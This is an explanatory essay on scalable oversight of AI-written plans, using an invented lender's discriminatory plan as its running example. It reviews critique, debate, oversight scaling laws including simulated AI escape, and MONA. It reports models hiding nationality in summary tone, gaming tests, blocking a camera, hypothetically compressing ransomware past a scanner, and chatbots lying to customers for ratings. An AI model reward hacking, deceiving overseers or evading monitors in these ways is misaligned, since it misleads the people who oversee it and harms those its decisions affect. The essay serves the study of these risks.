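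Some of this disagreement may come from the audits themselves. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers hiring, lending and triage, and found that ties and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as the demographic differences under study. Suppose a model compares two equally good applicants, one from group A and one from group B, and favours whoever comes first by 10 percentage points and group A by 3. It picks A 63 per cent of the time if the auditor always lists A first, but only 43 per cent if B always comes first, which makes it seem biased against A. Using both orders equally often gives 53 per cent, which shows the model's 3-point preference for A.

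An audit that records only the final decision can also miss differences in how strongly the model favours each applicant. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) had a language model decide on mortgage applications, answering only "A" for approve or "B" for deny. The researchers compared the model's scores for the two answers. The higher score determined the decision, and the gap showed how confident the model was. If the gap in favour of approval is 4 for one applicant and 0.5 for another, the model approves both, but a slightly worse credit record could lead it to deny the second. Approval rates that are equal now may therefore become unequal if the applicants change.

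None of these audits would catch the residence rule. If two applicants have each lived at their address for one year and differ only in that one has a name common among recent migrants, the rule refuses both, so the audit finds no discrimination. Testing 10,000 such pairs would give the same result, even though the whole plan falls far more heavily on group B. An audit that changes only the name holds constant the proxies through which the plan excludes people. A model could therefore pass every name-swap test when deciding loan applications and still write the lender's plan when acting as a consultant.

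### A test for indirect exclusion

A direct test would have a model write whole plans and then measure whom those plans exclude. Researchers could invent a lender with 10,000 applicants and decide for each one which group they belong to, how long they have lived at their address and whether they would repay. The model would receive the records without the group labels and a plain request to raise profits, with no list of options to choose from. The request would not mention fairness, because that might remind the model of the issue or suggest that it is being tested.

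People who don't know the purpose of the study would then turn each plan into rules and apply the rules to the applicants. For every plan, the researchers could calculate the selection ratio, count the refused applicants in each group who would have repaid, and record whether the plan mentions the exclusion. Unlike a real lender, the researchers would know who would have repaid, because they invented the applicants.

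The researchers could also search for other rules that earn at least as much and refuse fewer people in the disadvantaged group, since a low ratio alone doesn't show that a plan does harm. If such rules exist, the lender didn't need to refuse so many of these people to make its profit.

Suppose 30 of 200 plans exclude a group needlessly and without saying so. That is 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. To judge whether that rate is high, the researchers would need to compare it with the rate in plans from human consultants who received the same records and request, since the consultants might do worse.

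The researchers could then make the changes in the table of routes one at a time. In one version of the lender case, length of residence would have no connection with repayment, so a model that still recommended the residence rule would be repeating a pattern from elsewhere. In another version, the records would include the group labels, so that the model could work out the exclusion for itself. If its working notes contained the ratio of 0.58 but its plan left it out, that would be some evidence of concealment, especially if the plan included the ratio once the manager said she wouldn't object.

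Researchers could give Shen and colleagues' consultancy problems to AI systems as realistic requests, then apply the resulting proposals to invented customers to measure how often a proposal that graders considered ethical still excludes people.

The rate would depend heavily on the invented applicants. If migrant status is almost perfectly correlated with length of residence, nearly any rule about addresses will exclude migrants, so the researchers would need several lenders, with the correlation stronger among some lenders' applicants than others'. They would also have to model who applies, or the test would miss the effect of closing branches.

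## Can AI assistance let people judge a plan they could not judge alone?

Other AI systems could help a reviewer who can't judge a plan alone by splitting it into parts she can check, pointing out its flaws, or debating it in front of her. She then judges the help instead of the whole plan, so the method works only if the help is easier to judge than the plan. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this a key assumption.

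### Splitting the plan into parts

In task decomposition, a person or an AI system splits a hard question into easier ones, people or AI helpers answer them, and someone combines the answers. If a part is still too hard, they split it again. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2018 proposal by Christiano and two colleagues, iterated amplification, which uses the combined answers to train a model. The improved model can then help with harder questions.

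The method suits a long calculation because any error must be in one of the steps, so the calculation is correct exactly when both halves are correct. Halving a calculation of 1,024 steps ten times leaves a single step that anyone can check.

Decomposition fails for the lender's plan if each helper checks one rule. Each of the three rules passes the four-fifths test on its own, and only their combination excludes people, so every helper would answer correctly without anyone checking the whole plan.

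Asking what share of each group's potential applicants would get a loan under the whole plan would reveal the problem. Potential applicants include people whom a branch closure would stop from applying. With the applicants' records, an AI helper could answer most of this in seconds, and the manager could check the arithmetic. But someone still has to choose which groups to compare.

Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a plan expands into ten towns, and a separate reviewer for each town correctly estimates a 10 per cent chance of heavy losses there. If the risks are independent, the chance of heavy losses in all ten is one in ten billion. If they all depend on whether there is a recession, the chance is 10 per cent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

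The same paper points out that some parts will still need judgement and that experts may disagree about them, for example about how far repayment records from one city apply to borrowers in another. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open whether this is true for difficult research.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that splits a sentence into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. Showing people its reasoning about each claim, along with the evidence, did not significantly improve their accuracy. But the claims in a sentence are much simpler than the parts of a business plan, so this is weak, indirect evidence against the idea that breaking a plan into parts would help people judge it.

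### Asking a model for flaws

In critique, a model reads a request and its answer, then lists the answer's flaws. The reviewer checks each criticism before rating the answer. For the lender, the most useful criticism would be that the three rules together refuse more than half of group B. The manager might never have thought of this, but she could ask for the calculation behind it.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had hidden on purpose. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time when they could see eight AI-written critiques, compared with 27 per cent without them. The share of the labellers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed.

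Most of the AI's criticisms concerned something a summary had left out. This is encouraging for the lender, whose plan leaves out the people it refuses. But a critic can find omissions in a summary by comparing it with the original text, whereas no text lists everything a lending plan should have mentioned.

The researchers also compared models' ability to recognize a flawed answer with their ability to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the two abilities did not clearly narrow. A critic might therefore give the lender's plan a low score without telling the manager whom the plan excludes.

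In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs CriticGPT should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example.

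Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but reported fewer imaginary bugs, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false criticisms.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person checked the answer using the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it flagged a problem.

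CriticGPT attached each criticism to a quoted passage, and the researchers did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. The lender's exclusion is spread across three rules, so a critic that comments on one passage at a time could miss it. The researchers also did not train a new model on the improved ratings, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better models. Both OpenAI studies used models much weaker than today's, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

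Recursive reward modelling, a 2018 proposal described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), repeats this kind of help with each new model. Models that have learned to predict people's preferences give feedback to other models, and successively better reward models help train more powerful systems.

A developer could start with a helper that calculates acceptance rates by group, since people can check its work. People could use that helper to train a critic of short lending plans, then use that critic to train another for 150-page strategies. But mistakes can pass from one stage to the next. If people at the first stage compared only men with women, the later critics may never learn to check how a plan treats migrants. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and did not know whether it would work for the later steps.

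### People, AI and both together

Jain and colleagues studied what people add when an AI critic outperforms most of them. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had participants and an AI fact-checker judge whether the sentences were accurate.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
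| AI, with people deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid attempts that gave its most common verdict. People decided the 280 sentences on which this share was 62 per cent or less. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of them, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3 per cent. Using the people's verdicts therefore added about 30 correct ones, which explains the rise from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

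The way the AI's help was displayed also affected people's accuracy. When the AI showed its verdict together with its reasoning, people judged the sentences it had got wrong less accurately than they would have unaided. The best display contained only search results and quotations. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and did not significantly change it when the AI was wrong. It might therefore be better for a helper to show the lender's manager a table of acceptance rates than to tell her that the plan is fair.

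These benefits did not last. Participants improved with practice, and a later group from the same pool reached 82.7 per cent accuracy without help. By then the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Letting people decide the uncertain cases still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3 per cent.

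Asking people only about uncertain cases might not help with the lender's plan. An AI reviewer that did not account for migrants might rate the plan as fine with high confidence, so no person would be asked to check it. The experiment also treated skilled raters' verdicts as the right answers, and no comparable verdicts exist on what a new lending plan will do.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge weaker than the model it is judging. One AI model answered programming problems or logic puzzles and defended its answers. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether each answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

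In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also did less of its own checking when it could read a critic's opinion. Longer exchanges made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided almost all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, and every problem had an answer that a computer could check.

### Letting two systems argue

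In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, usually a person or a less capable model, decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems by rewarding the winner. They argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar must defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to expose only one false part. Debate is meant to give the reviewer of a plan the advantage that an attacker has in software security, by having an AI system attack the plan for her.

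*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. They narrow the disagreement to a single step, and then to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one path down, so the judge has to check only one of them.

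In a short debate about the lender's plan, the defender might argue that the plan is fair because each rule passes the four-fifths test. The opponent might reply that most people in group B fail at least one rule. The judge could then settle the point by asking for a count from the applicants' records.

But the opponent will bring this up only if doing so helps it win. If the question is whether the plan will raise profit, the right answer is yes, and neither side gains by mentioning the people refused. The manager would have to ask a broader question, such as whether a lender that wants to treat applicants fairly should adopt the plan.

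### The obfuscated-arguments problem

A dishonest debater can also win by making the false step impossible to find. Barnes described this problem in 2020, and it had arisen in experiments as well as in theory. In her mathematical example, a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false, but the test does not reveal the factors.

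The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The opponent knows the argument is wrong but loses because the rules require it to find the mistake.

A dishonest defender of the lender's plan could divide the 3,631 refused applicants into a hundred small categories and claim that the lender was right about each category. General repayment statistics might show that many of these people would have repaid, but the opponent couldn't identify which ones, because none of them got loans.

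In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover, rather than the estimator, then has to find a mistake. It chooses a claim and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward when the estimator's error is larger, but only if it correctly argued that the probability was too high or too low.

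Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which, so the estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the prover picks a claim at random, it is probably true, and the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most one percentage point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

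In return, the method may reject correct arguments that depend too heavily on small details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being reversed, the chance that these reversals reverse the main conclusion must be at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing a quarter of these would remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

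"This plan treats no group unfairly" is a less stable conclusion, because one mistreated group is enough to make it false. If the prover splits it into claims about ten groups, ρ is 10. The method is expected to save a lot of work over checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims, and here the two are equal.

These guarantees are mathematical and assume ideal conditions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version by changing the definition of stability.

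### Experiments with weaker judges

Debate has helped judges most when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than they were alone. The lender's manager is closer to the first situation if the debaters have applicants' records that she hasn't studied, but she would still need a way to check the figures they quote.

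In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same kind of choice without hiding a source text. Their experiments with people had 507 participants in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

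In a comparison condition called consultancy, one copy of the model argued unopposed for an assigned answer, which was false half the time. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. Because the debate group started lower, the gap of about 9 percentage points between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage than the 16-point rise. People who had read a debate still did not do very well, since they scored about 58 per cent and guessing would give 50.

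A manager who questions the AI system that wrote her plan is much like a judge in consultancy. But Elasky and colleagues point out that making a consultant defend false answers can make consultancy look worse than it is. The lender's adviser, by contrast, would presumably recommend a plan that it rated highly itself.

Reading debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. This matters for training because developers can't afford to have people judge every debate and would need AI judges for most of them.

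AI systems may help a judge more by working together than by competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker AI judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when two models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when the models debated. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2026 experiments that used debate in training. One found that debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

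Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to measure accuracy. But someone judging a lending plan has to predict what will happen. Researchers could test this more closely by using old business plans whose results became known only after the models' training data ended. Debaters would argue about each plan, and researchers would compare the judges' predictions with what happened. They would need many plans, since a good plan can fail through bad luck. They would also need records of the people the plans affected.

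### When the author gets further ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how oversight might change as the gap in capability grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to evade it. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the other system's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

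1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning if its rating equals the other system's, and a 9 per cent chance if it is 400 points behind. A system's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability, to an extent that varies. In the model, skill stays flat until the system is capable enough to play, then rises steadily, and levels off once there is little left to learn. Oversight gets easier if general ability improves the overseer's skill faster than it improves the other system's skill at evasion.

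The researchers had AI models play four games, then used the results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed if the system it oversaw were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimated success rates were 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about hidden identities, 10.0 per cent in finding deliberate flaws in code, and 9.4 per cent in preventing a simulated AI escape. The estimate for debate was 51.7 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a judge guessing at random.

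These estimates allow for using trusted models in stages, with each one overseeing a slightly stronger one. Shorter gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, but the actual opponent is 400 points more capable. Overseeing it directly succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With one model in between, each of the two stages succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four stages, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 52 per cent.

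The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers told the models to deceive, while the lender gave no such instruction. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a manager would miss the lender's exclusion. They are better evidence that a method's success depends on the task, and that help from a stronger model does not necessarily make up for a stronger author.

### Helpers with the same blind spots

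An AI helper may miss a problem for the same reason the plan's author did. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), training data and training methods as reasons AI systems' errors may be related. If a model never thinks of recent migrants when it writes a plan, a second copy may not think of them when it reviews the plan. In a debate between two copies, neither side would mention them.

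Suppose three AI checkers each miss an exclusion in 30 per cent of plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 2.7 per cent of plans. But suppose they share a blind spot that makes them all miss it in the same 20 per cent of plans, and each misses it independently in 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each checker still has a 30 per cent error rate, but all three miss the exclusion in about 20 per cent of plans, and adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help.

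The paper argues that this risk exists but does not measure how often it happens. Jain and colleagues' results show the benefit of having reviewers with different weaknesses. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the combined result because they did better on the sentences that were hardest for the AI.

Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss their answers. When the judges were similar, those who started in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. A lender could diversify its panel by using models from different developers, though they may have learned from much of the same text. A person who knows how recent migrants find housing and open bank accounts might add more than another model.

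### Disagreements about values

The manager, the critic and both debaters could agree on whom the lender's plan excludes, how much profit it adds, and how many refused applicants would have repaid, and still disagree about whether the profit justifies the refusals. Researchers have no answer key for that question, so they can't measure whether a judge became more accurate.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary partly because people are by definition better than AI systems at saying what people prefer. One objection is that people's answers are inconsistent and change with how someone presents the options, so a few considered verdicts may not represent their values well. The choice of people also matters, because the manager's preferences differ from the applicants', and a panel that included recent migrants might draw the line elsewhere.

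An AI assistant could still make the choice clearer by telling the manager that dropping any one of the three rules would raise the selection ratio from 0.58 to 0.69, and by estimating the effect on profit and defaults. But someone would have to decide how much profit the lender should give up for the higher ratio.

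## Is it better to judge a plan's steps or its results?

Critics and debaters help a reviewer judge a plan before anyone carries it out, but developers also have to decide what to reward in training. They can reward the steps or reasoning a reviewer approves of, which is called process supervision, or the measured result regardless of the steps, which is called outcome supervision. Rewarding steps is safer when a system could fake the result, and rewarding results is more useful when reviewers can't tell a good step from a bad one. Neither method would reliably stop the lender's plan, because its three rules look reasonable and its profits are real.

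### Software judged on paper or after release

Paul Christiano compares the two approaches using a system that writes software for a business. Under process supervision, someone reads the code, has the system explain its decisions, and evaluates both without running the code. Under outcome supervision, the business runs the code, monitors how much computing power it uses, and checks user feedback from the first hour after release.

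Judging plans only on paper, without seeing their results, may make the AI system less useful. Running an engineer's code is a very good way to evaluate it, and Christiano thinks running it matters more as engineers get better and their employer becomes less able to judge their decisions. He therefore expects businesses to feel pressure to reward outcomes.

But outcome rewards also favour software that only appears to work. A program can score well by altering its logs or faking reports from users. If the business discovers this months later, it can mark those cases as failures and retrain the system. The system may then learn not to tamper, or to tamper only in ways nobody will discover. Suppose 95 of 100 versions of a system tamper whenever this improves the first hour's results, and the other five tamper only when they can avoid discovery for good. Penalising every discovered case would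 remove the 95 and leave the five. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques.

A business would probably notice tampering that hurt its own profits, but it has less reason to act when most of the harm falls on other people. Many large polluters have kept polluting despite decades of evidence about climate change. The lender's plan likewise hurts people outside the firm.

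### Credit for individual steps

Outcome rewards are also imprecise. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that they are fairly easy to collect but arrive late and can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that common outcome-based methods give every intermediate decision the same credit. Suppose two of the lender's rules each raise profit by $80,000 and the third lowers it by $45,500. Total profit rises by $114,500, so these methods reward all three.

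Rewarding individual steps can help with this. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis model trained with step rewards answered 78.7 per cent of questions correctly on one benchmark and 64.8 per cent on another. When trained with outcome rewards alone, it did worse on both, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps as its answers became less varied. However, the benchmark questions had known answers, which a lending strategy does not have.

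*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can make training less stable and produce needlessly long reasoning. They can also reward the wrong step. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for avoiding this, which amounts to requiring that the steps with the highest reward also lead to the best outcome. Suppose a reviewer gives the residence rule 8 points and a rule based on income records 6, although the income rule would produce better results. A system trained on her scores will learn the residence rule. If she gives both rules 8 points, it could learn either.

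### Approving one step at a time

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, normally counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. A system can therefore learn to take an early step mainly because it makes a later result easier to fake. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), tries to prevent it by training the system only on the immediate reward for each step, which includes a reviewer's judgment of how useful the step will be later.

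The system takes one step, such as summarising the lender's records. A reviewer predicts how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The system receives her approval plus any immediate reward, and training adjusts it to do well on that step alone. This repeats for each step. The system can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only because the reviewer thought each step would be useful later.

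In this invented example, the system can write a neutral summary or one that slants a later decision.

| First step | Reward for this step | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral summary | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Slanted summary | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted summary because its total is higher, while MONA uses only the reviewer's scores and favours the neutral one, 6 to 5. The reviewer doesn't have to notice the slant, as long as she doesn't prefer the slanted version. If she gave both summaries 6, the system would have no reason under MONA to prefer either.

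Rewarding steps does not by itself prevent cheating. If training still adds up the rewards from all the steps, the system learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, even if that score is undeserved. Farquhar and colleagues gave two versions of their systems the same step rewards, and only the ordinary version, which was trained on the total, learned to cheat.

They also describe how this could happen in business. A system rewarded for making money with a computer discovers that it can send ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. Its developer scans all outgoing code and penalises anything malicious. Ordinary training could teach the system to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward, because the reviewer would see no benefit in it.

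### The loan experiment

One of the MONA experiments resembles the lender's case. The researchers generated applications for $5,000 loans and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They reversed a random 30 per cent of the labels, then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, cash flow matched the label 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always matched it.

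Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to summarise each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from that summary alone. A separate copy of the model penalised any summary that mentioned nationality or hinted at it. A decision that matched the label earned 1 point and a mismatch lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

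With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never received the penalty. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Changing nationality across many applications greatly reduced the model's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect.

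The penalty does not seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think it did so because it tended to avoid the subject before training.

MONA stopped the hidden use of nationality, but it did not make the acceptance rates equal. Given how the researchers built the data, about 70 per cent of Welsh applicants have an income above their expenses, compared with 30 per cent of English applicants. A model that decides purely on cash flow has a selection ratio of 30/70, or 0.43, even lower than the lender's 0.58. The researchers considered this fairer than using nationality, which would mean accepting every Welsh applicant and no English ones. But a system trained this way can still use a permitted criterion that correlates with group membership, as the residence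 rule does.

### Other tests of MONA

In a programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. After about 500 training steps, the version with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The version trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on withheld tests. The researchers had told both versions to write bad code at the start, because the model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

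The third experiment was a game on a four-by-four grid. The system was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that the system cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. With MONA, it did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

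The approval in that test came from a perfect solution to the game, and no reviewer of business plans has an equivalent. Heath also tried approval from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the system never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the system may not have trained for long enough. So it is unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect reviewer, though the original researchers found that some random error in the approval did little harm.

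Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment in which two systems bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the systems to take turns winning at very low prices. The systems sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### What approval costs and what it can't fix

MONA gives a system no credit for the later success of a step that the reviewer doesn't understand. This protects her from harmful strategies she can't follow, but it also prevents the system from learning excellent ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A reviewer would probably have given the move low approval. The manager could also give low approval to a lending plan that was both fairer and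 more profitable if it depended on an idea she had never seen.

If the approval were perfect, MONA would find the best strategy. If the approval came from an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do after each step, the system would do at least as well as the expert. Both results are mathematical and assume that training always finds the highest-scoring step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They suggested it for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

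MONA also doesn't prevent harmful steps that the reviewer approves. A flattering answer earns her approval immediately, so the system can learn sycophancy without planning ahead. The system also still has an incentive to mislead her about a step's consequences. The manager would approve the residence rule because it reduces defaults, and training with MONA would then teach the system to recommend it.

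If the system writes the whole plan in one answer, there is only one step, so MONA is the same as ordinary training on the reviewer's rating. The researchers advise developers to use steps small enough for reviewers to evaluate accurately. But if the lender's system proposed one rule at a time, the manager would miss the rules' combined effect unless she considered the earlier ones when judging each new one.

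Letting her see what each step leads to could improve her approval, but in the loan experiment this brought the cheating back. The researchers had a separate, unchanging copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used the result of that decision as the approval. The system learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions, so nationality affected the outcome again.

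Consulting better forecasters could fail in a similar way. If traders in a prediction market noticed the nationality hidden in a summary, they could correctly forecast a high score without mentioning how the system would achieve it. The reviewer would then approve the summary because of the trick she wanted to prevent.

### Rating a plan after seeing its consequences

*RLHS*, a Princeton paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, takes the opposite approach. It recommends hindsight feedback, which a reviewer gives after seeing real or simulated consequences, over foresight feedback, which rests on the reviewer's prediction of them.

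Foresight feedback is easy to game because the system's answer also affects the prediction. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of a shop's three models has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest chatbot tells her that none is suitable, so she expects 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that one of them has 8K. If she is 90 per cent sure this is true, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the dishonest chatbot higher. But the television she then buys is worth −1 to her.

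Hindsight simulation adds a stage between the answer and the rating. The customer, who may be a person or a language model, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model, or a separate copy of the same one, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets her requirement. She sees that result and rates the chatbot, and training rewards the answers she prefers.

The simulator does not receive the conversation, so the chatbot can't persuade it that the television has 8K. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's answers don't affect the simulator's errors. But the chatbot still affects what the customer buys. If the simulator always overrates a certain brand, a chatbot that steers people towards that brand will get better ratings. The MONA loan experiment showed a similar weakness when the system learned to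 influence a separate decision-maker.

The mathematical result in *RLHS* concerns how much of the future the reviewer sees. If she sees N steps of consequences, the most that the remaining steps can change the comparison between two answers is

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 when she sees no later steps, about 3.1 when she sees ten, and less than 0.05 when she sees 50. With enough hindsight, her preferences come arbitrarily close to those she would have if she saw everything.

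This assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits, that later consequences count for less, and that she is more likely to prefer the better answer when the difference is larger. It also assumes that she sees what actually happened. The result does not show that a simulation is accurate, and it covers only the value to the user.

### Chatbots trained with hindsight

The researchers trained small language models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and simulated the consequences in the main experiments. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

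In the shopping task, a customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives average results for Llama 2 7B after reinforcement learning, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What the ratings were based on | Customer's rating | Value to the customer |
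|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Consequences simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers almost completely satisfied but much worse off than if they had bought nothing. Even the less accurate simulator avoided this outcome.

The researchers then tested two versions of a newer small model with 200 people. Each person used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After learning whether any product they had bought met their requirement, they rated the chatbot again.

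| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a poor guide to the quality of advice, at least when a chatbot has information that its users lack.

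The training ratings came from a language model playing a customer, so the researchers checked whether people would agree with it. They compared its preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that it nearly always would, because a model that agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time would still match all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The shopping task also has a clear requirement that a product either meets or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what a good lending strategy should achieve.

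### Would the simulation include the refused applicants?

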